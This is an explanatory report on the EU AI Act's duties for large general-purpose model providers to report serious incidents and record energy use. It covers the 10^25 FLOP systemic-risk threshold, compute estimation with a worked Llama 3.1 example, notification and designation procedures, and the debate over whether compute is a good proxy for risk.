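# Serious-incident reporting and energy disclosure duties for large general-purpose AI models

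## What are the two duties, and whom do they bind?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and the Council amended it in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. The Act includes two duties for developers of large AI models to give information to the authorities. Article 55(1)(c) requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents, such as when an AI system leads to a death or serious harm to property. A wider group, covering most developers of general-purpose models, must keep a record of how much energy each model consumes. This duty comes from Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI, which lists what a developer's technical documentation must contain.

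### Models, training compute and providers

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on large amounts of data and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs improve. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Training uses electricity mostly before the model's release, while inference uses it for as long as people use the model.

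Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Two sizes matter under the AI Act, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. A machine that performed a million billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach the first and more than three centuries to reach the second, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

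Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. It sets no numerical threshold, but the Commission added one in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The test is only an indicator, because a model above the threshold may lack the generality that the definition requires, and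 one below it may still be general enough. The guidelines are not law. They set out for companies how the Commission will approach enforcement, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Both duties fall on whoever provides the model. A model is a component that becomes an AI system when a company adds further parts, such as a user interface, the European Commission's example. Chatbots are systems with a model inside them, and AI agents, which are programs that take actions as well as producing text, typically are too.

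Both duties bind the model's provider. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, Article 3(3) sets two conditions for being a model provider. The company must develop the model or have it developed, and must place it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. This includes offering it as a download, through a cloud service, or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The European Commission also counts some internal use, where a company relies on the model for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The rules apply wherever the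 company is based, so an American or Chinese developer that offers its model in the EU is also a provider.

A bank that builds a customer-service tool on somebody else's model does not become the model's provider and has neither duty, even if its staff are the first to see something go wrong. The same is usually true of a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). On the Commission's reading, such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and even then it only has to document what it changed and the new training data it used.

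### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has these advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the amount the Commission uses as an indicator that a model is general-purpose.

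Providers of these models must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. They report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Because tracking and documenting are also required, a provider needs a way to detect incidents in place before any happen. The same article also requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

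The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Recital 115, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets beside the article, calls for reporting when the development or use of a model causes a serious incident despite the provider's efforts to identify and prevent risks. Much of the evidence is then in the provider's hands. A regulator may learn from a newspaper that a hospital's software failed, but it cannot see the model's logs or the developer's pre-release tests. It also cannot easily tell whether the same fault has occurred at other customers, each of whom knows only of its own case. The provider can also retrain or restrict the model, which is a good reason to ask about corrective measures in the same report.

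### The duty to record energy use

The energy duty is less visible because it is one line in a long list. Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to draw up technical documentation for each general-purpose model, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. In the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, an annotated copy of the list, the items for all providers include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of the training data, the computational resources and time used for training, and finally the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the energy figure may estimate it from the computational resources used, so metering is not compulsory.

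Providers must report serious incidents without being asked. They keep the energy figure on file until an authority requests it, and the AI Act does not oblige them to publish it, though the same article does require them to publish a summary of the content they used for training. "Disclosure" of energy use under the Act therefore means disclosure to a regulator, and confidentiality rules cover what the regulator receives.

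The record's purpose has to be inferred from other parts of the Act. Article 1 includes environmental protection among the interests that the law serves. Article 53(5) addresses the purpose more directly. It empowers the European Commission to set out methods for measuring and calculating compute and energy, so that documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable", according to the text on the Commission's *Article 53* page. Without such a record, a model's electricity use is hard to determine, because a data centre's meter measures the whole building's use, which may include training, inference and unrelated work for many customers. The developer is far better placed than anyone outside to say how much of the total belongs to each model.

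### Who is bound by which duty

Providers of systemic-risk models have both duties, because Article 55 adds to the obligations in Article 53. Other providers have only the energy duty, except for some open-source providers, which have neither.

| Kind of general-purpose model | Report serious incidents? | Record energy use? |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk, whether open-source or not | Yes | Yes |
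| Without systemic risk, not open-source | No | Yes |
| Without systemic risk, open-source under Article 53(2) | No | No |

The open-source exception applies only if the licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the parameters, including the weights (the numbers that training produced), and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission adds that the licence must allow all this "without monetisation", a phrase that does not appear in Article 53(2). A company that publishes its weights but forbids some uses may fail to qualify, even if its model is commonly called "open". Providers that qualify still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content.

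The Commission justifies the exception by arguing that open models support research and innovation and are transparent by nature. This is reasonable for most of the technical documentation, since anyone can download the model and examine it, but less so for energy. An outsider can run the model and measure how much energy inference uses on a particular machine, but cannot tell from the weights how much electricity training took. The Act does not require a record of that figure for qualifying open-source models.

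### The AI Office and the Code of Practice

The AI Office receives the incident reports and can ask for the energy records. Article 3(47) defines it as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency, and every mention of the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. Under Article 88, the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so national authorities may receive information about an incident but do not supervise the model's provider under these rules.

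The Act states both duties briefly, and much of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts delivered the final Code to the European Commission on 10 July 2025, after input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for the technical documentation, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists energy and compute, for both training and inference, among the form's headings. The Safety and Security chapter, which concerns only systemic-risk models, covers incident reporting.

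Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that its documentation, including the energy figure, meets the Act. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. Providers that do not sign still have the same duties and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

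Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. Under the "presumption of conformity" in EU product law, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply, and the authorities have to show that it nevertheless broke the law. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) attach this presumption to harmonised standards, to the extent that those standards cover the duties, but not to codes of practice. The legislators confirmed this in 2026, when they wrote in recital 41 of the amending regulation that such codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory can still cite the Code as evidence that it complies. This evidence is good, because the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have both confirmed the Code as adequate, but it is not conclusive. Conversely, the Code does not create binding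 obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, so a breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act.

### Dates, and what changed in 2026

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a date that the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* traces to Article 113(b) of the Act. The Commission could not enforce them, including through fines, until 2 August 2026. During that first year, the AI Office offered to work with signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider may therefore have to report to the AI Office about its newest model but not yet about an older one that is still on sale.

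The 2026 amendment changed almost none of this. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those for certain uses in employment or in medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it postponed nothing for general-purpose models. Article 113(b), Annex XI and the definition of a serious incident are unchanged. The Commission keeps its power to prescribe methods for measuring energy use. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

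The amendment replaced only one paragraph in Articles 51 to 56, Article 56(6). The old version let the Commission give a code of practice "general validity" throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding decision that carries out a law. The new version removes that power. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its view of the code's adequacy. It can still impose common rules under Article 56(9) if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

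Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although no procedure for approval remains. Read literally, the phrase would require every signatory to prove compliance by other means, which would leave the rest of each provision with little purpose. Recital 41 supports the more sensible reading, that providers may rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns the representatives of non-EU companies, but presumably means Article 55(2). A recital cannot override an article, but it can help a court interpret one.

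The amendment also created an incident duty that is easy to mistake for the one in Article 55. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk AI systems that the AI Office supervises must report serious incidents to the Office instead of a national authority. A system can come under the Office's supervision because, for example, the same company developed both the system and the model inside it. The Article 75(1a) duty concerns the system and follows the procedure in Article 73. A company that sells a high-risk system built on its own systemic-risk model could have to report under both Article 55 and Article 75(1a).

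## Which models count as having systemic risk, and how is training compute counted?

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore changes as the technology improves, and the Commission has said that it does not read the phrase as a fixed level.

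Comparing capabilities directly is difficult, and the Act leaves the choice of tests largely to later rules. Article 51(2) provides a simpler route by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that it adopts under powers granted by the legislators. It had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text on its *Article 51* page.

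The presumption applies automatically, so once a model passes 10^25 FLOP, its provider has the extra duties, including the duty to report serious incidents. The status of a model that matches the best systems with less compute is less clear. Read literally, Article 51(1)(a) covers it, because the article refers to capabilities and uses compute only as a presumption. However, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only events involving compute currently require a provider to notify the Commission. In practice, the Commission would probably have to find such a model and designate it.

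### What counts towards the total

The Commission defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To determine whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, the provider must instead count the cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

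| Include in the cumulative total | May leave out |
|---|---|
| The main pre-training run and later fine-tuning | Evaluations, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) |
| Generating synthetic training data (data produced by a model) that is not public | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Generating samples that the provider then discards, if it made them to select the best | Exploratory research, and failed experiments whose results the provider discards |
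| Training any earlier models whose weights the provider merges or uses as a starting point | Training a parent model for distillation |
| Any other compute that directly updates the parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score outputs during training |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Under the rule on discarded samples, a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten. The same reasoning seems to cover much of modern reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones. The guidelines do not name this case, but the attempts are also unpublished data that a model generated for training.

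There is an exception for distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. If a developer spent 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then distilled it into a small one, the small model's total would leave out the 10^26 FLOP. It would include the compute used to generate unpublished training data with the large model, but that is normally a small fraction of the original run. A distilled model can therefore be very capable and still fall well below the threshold.

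The total can also grow after release. The Commission treats all development by the same provider, from the start of the large pre-training run onwards, as part of the same model. If a company releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 2.5 × 10^24 to improve it, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. Releasing the improved version under a new name would not reset the count.

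### Two ways to estimate compute

Providers may use any method of estimation. The Commission describes two, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware.

For many large language models, the design-based method reduces to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that the model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward to get a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. Tokens count again each time the developer reuses the same data. One model in the Commission's examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

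Because the formula multiplies model size by the amount of training data, training a small model can take more compute than training a large one. The Commission's examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens, and one with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens.

The formula is an approximation for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters on each token, so entering the total number would overstate the compute. Providers of those models can use the more general version of the method, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass.

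The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data or for each other. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a provider cannot lower its total by training with less precise numbers.

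An estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure is 30% higher, the model used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines do not explain how to treat such a case. The presumption in Article 51(2) depends on the actual amount, and the Commission's guidelines cannot change that, so a provider with an estimate above roughly 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP has good reason to measure more carefully.

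### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Most leading developers no longer publish the inputs to these formulas. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model that it released in July 2024. The model is dense, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure and rates it as high-precision.

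Meta also published the chip time, 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100. The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for this chip in its own examples. At full speed for the whole time, the chips would have performed:

(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 by 1.1 × 10^26 gives a utilisation of about 35%, which is plausible for a run across thousands of chips. This is a check on consistency, and a fairly weak one, because the utilisation is worked out from the first result and not measured separately. It would still have exposed a large error. A result of 5% or 120% would have meant that at least one of the published numbers was wrong. (The chip hours are also useful for estimating the electricity that the run used.)

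The example also shows how much the hardware method depends on utilisation. At the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples, Llama's chip hours would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the figure from the first formula would be 31% below that estimate, just outside the permitted margin. Llama's classification would not change, since both results are far above the 10^25 threshold, but the assumption could change the classification of a model near it. A provider that uses the hardware method should therefore measure utilisation instead of assuming it.

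### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after its model passes the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the two weeks can also start earlier, when "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers of large models reserve their chips well in advance and can usually predict their total training compute. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate it before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its compute during training and afterwards.

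As a result, the Commission may learn of a model months before it is usable. The Act generally does not apply to research and development before a product reaches the market, but the Commission considers that some duties, including notification, cover the development of models that the provider intends to place on the market.

The notification must give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine. Even without a notification, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk. The provider's duties, including incident reporting, then date from when the model met the condition, not from the Commission's decision.

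### Arguing that a model is not systemic

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue, along with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks even though it is above the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof. The most promising argument is that the model does not match the most advanced models, and the Commission asks for evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It also strongly advises providers to include details of the model's architecture, data and training methods.

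The provider has to present enough evidence to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a model slightly above this threshold now seems to have a reasonable case, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 had used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, 46 times the threshold. But a small margin is not enough by itself, because good data or training methods can make a model much more capable than expected from its compute.

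In the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards against systemic risks still presents those risks, so a provider cannot avoid its duties under Article 55 by arguing that safeguards have made the model safe. The provider should instead use the safeguards to meet those duties. This position makes practical sense because, if safeguards could remove a model from the category, its provider would no longer have to test whether they worked or report incidents in which they failed.

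The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. The Commission can also reverse its decision if the information turns out to be incorrect or seriously incomplete.

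### Designation and the scientific panel

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold. In doing so, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, and the types of input and output. It also lists the model's measured capabilities, its autonomy and access to tools, its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end-users. A model's reach counts as high, unless shown otherwise, if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

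The criteria also connect the two duties in this report, because the Commission may use other indications of the amount of compute in place of a FLOP figure, including the estimated energy consumption of training. The energy record could therefore help the Commission assess a model whose compute is uncertain.

Annex XIII gives no weights or minimum scores. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduce, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The European Commission has added that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for models used in AI agents. The Commission could give more detail on the criteria in a delegated act, but this may take some time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that the Commission had given low priority to rules on the designation criteria in an internal document.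 The Commission can still designate models without these rules, since the annex is already law.

For a model designated under Annex XIII, the extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

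The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The second ground could help uncover a model whose provider failed to notify the Commission as required. After an alert, the Commission can inform the AI Board, use its investigative powers, and then decide whether to classify the model.

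The implementing regulation in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to support an alert. With all 60 seats filled, that means 31 experts, so a small group could not send one alone, even with a well-founded suspicion. The power to issue alerts, under Article 90, has applied only since 2 August 2026, and the panel had just held its first meeting when the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) appeared that month.

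### The lower threshold, and companies that modify models

Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model. The Commission's compute indicator for general-purpose models is 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that this is ten times the draft figure. The Commission explains that several of the smaller models behind the draft figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it did not consider them representative of the models the Act should cover.

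A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it performs a narrow set of tasks. The same is true of models that only play chess or forecast the weather.

The one-third rule sets a high threshold for companies that modify another company's model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 10 million H100 hours at the utilisation calculated above. Very few companies could afford that, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify. A Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, said that businesses making only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened" with all the obligations.

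Many developers keep their compute figures secret, so a company may be unable to find out or estimate a third of the original model's training compute. In that case, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified version is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The company that modified it must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, including incident reporting. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such an extensive modification would change the risks.

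A company might also create a systemic-risk model by modifying one that was below the threshold. Suppose it takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3.1 × 10^24, slightly more than a third of the original compute. The Commission counts the compute behind any weights a developer starts from, so the total is 1.21 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The guidelines do not work through this case, but the one-third rule and the rule on counting earlier compute together appear to make the company the provider of a systemic-risk model.

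### How many models are above the threshold?

In its most recent detailed count, Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They include models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and several Chinese developers. The count stops in mid-2025, so the number today is certainly higher. Epoch AI also identified 22 models that were probably below the threshold but that it could not confidently rule out.

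Epoch AI separately projected that about 30 notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, by the start of 2027. The earlier count included 23 models estimated at between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If the projection is roughly right, the total above the EU's threshold is now probably more than 50.

These figures are not a count of the models the Act covers, because they include models from around the world, whether or not the developer offers them in the EU, and at least one, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, that was still in training at the time. Many of the estimates are also imprecise. Where a developer had not disclosed enough information, Epoch AI often inferred the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at an estimated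 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, could therefore have been below the threshold.

An official list would settle most of these questions. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Some secondary reports refer to designations in May 2026, but no known Commission decision or announcement supports them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German technology site heise, reports that in September, after the incidents involving AI agents, the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

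Providers have the same duties with or without a list. The lack of one mainly affects outsiders such as customers, researchers and journalists, who have no official way to check whether a provider had to report an incident.

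## Is training compute a good test of systemic risk?

The AI Act uses training compute to predict which models are the most capable, and capability to predict which models could cause large-scale harm. Either prediction can be wrong, but the test is still worth having if it is wrong less often than the alternatives or if regulators can apply it earlier.

### Why legislators chose compute

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that compute is a single number and easy to calculate. A developer can train a model to fail a benchmark, but it is hard to reduce compute without making the model weaker, at least with the methods the developer has at the time. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold mostly spares universities and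 start-ups.

The link between training compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have found in past models. As compute grows, a model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) falls fairly smoothly. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage when people misuse them or rely on them for important work. Heim and Koessler stress that these three links are all imperfect. Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly, for example, and the harm from a model also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

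They conclude that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, and evaluations to decide what safety measures a provider must take. The AI Act roughly follows this design, since a provider whose model is above the threshold must assess the model's risks and then reduce the ones it finds. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case for thresholds that trigger only procedural duties, since a company wrongly covered by them would only have to do some unnecessary paperwork. This argument suits incident reporting, which costs a provider fairly little if nothing goes wrong. It is weaker for the rest of Article 55, because evaluations and cybersecurity cost money whether or not the model is dangerous.

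Large training runs are also hard to hide because they occupy thousands of chips for months, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can measure their use without seeing the model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in another study titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, examined how a regulator could check a provider's figure. The regulator could compare the hardware-based and design-based estimates, or look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Checking with cloud companies would be harder because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, a developer can split its work among several companies, and the Commission's legal authority to demand the companies' data is unclear.

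### Where 10^25 came from

The legislators left no clear scientific justification for the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Erben and colleagues think the legislators probably chose it to capture the most advanced models of the time, and the historical data fit that explanation. Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act in December 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which uses Epoch AI's database, reports that no known model was above the threshold at the end of 2022 and four were a year later. The largest of the four, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about five times the threshold.

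That gap has since grown. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported in December 2026 that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put today's leading models at about 10^27 FLOP. He was arguing against a 10^25 threshold in proposed US rules, so he had a reason to emphasise the difference. But the figure is plausible, because Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 had already used nearly half that amount in early 2025. If Sacks is right, the EU's threshold has fallen from a fifth of the largest run to a hundredth. Restoring the original ratio would mean raising the threshold to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

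### The case against compute

Hooker (2024), the best-known critic, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that small models often outperform larger ones, that data quality and training techniques matter as much as scale, and that a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Hooker led a research group at Cohere, an AI developer that would benefit from lighter rules, but her arguments do not depend on that. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that the threshold departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one way of building a product over another.

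**Better algorithms.** Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with less compute. Hooker's point about small models is correct, but it often relies on comparing a new small model with an older large one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the most advanced language models of the same period have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Erben and colleagues found that training compute was still growing by a factor of four to five a year, faster than algorithms were improving, although they warn that algorithmic improvement is hard to measure. Developers have also tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models instead of reducing the compute they use.

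How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. Better algorithms help the largest training runs too, so compute remains nearly as good at identifying the most advanced models. Algorithmic progress is a much bigger problem if the threshold is meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, because that ability takes less compute to reach each year. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours the first purpose. Yet a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model appears. Erben and colleagues answer that society may adapt to older capabilities, for instance by using newer AI for defence. That may be true of cyberattacks, where developers can patch their software, but it is harder to assume for biological weapons.

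A distilled model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the large model it imitates. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat this as a way for capable models to stay below a threshold. The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, doubts that this would work in the EU, since Article 51(1)(a) also allows benchmarks and other technical tools to show that a model has high-impact capabilities. Erben and colleagues likewise rely on the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. These replies are legally sound, but they depend on the Commission finding the model and gathering the evidence, and there is no known case of it doing so.

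**Reinforcement learning after pre-training.** In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because reporting every fine-tuned version again would be a heavy burden. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as pre-training. That advice soon looked dated, because DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, used about 20% of its training compute after pre-training, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. The Commission's cumulative total includes later training, so reinforcement learning that uses a lot of compute still moves a model towards the threshold.

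Improvements made after pre-training are a greater problem, because a developer could keep the same base model for years and make it far more capable with very little additional compute. Erben and colleagues consider this the one development that would make compute thresholds useless. Lowering the threshold would not help much, as it would cover many ordinary models without reliably covering the dangerous ones. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this shift in 2025, since developers were still training ever larger models.

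**Extra compute at inference.** A model can also perform better if it reasons for longer before answering, or produces many answers and selects the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. However, Ord expects that a model at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, could not make good use of most of the compute if given 100,000 times the usual amount. Counting inference compute towards the threshold would also cause problems, because a model's legal status would then depend on how each customer used it. Ord suggests that a second, lower threshold might help.

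Erben and colleagues reply that inference techniques are mainly a matter for the companies that use a model, so they fall outside a test aimed at developers. This is unconvincing for models such as OpenAI's o1, which its developer designed to reason at length. A better answer is that the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether to designate it. But as with distillation, the model falls below the threshold, so the Commission has to notice it.

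### How many models will pass the threshold?

Hooker's objection to fixed numbers has held up best. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass various thresholds by the end of 2028. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a range for each year.

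The table shows their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three forecast columns give running totals, and the last covers only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
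| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

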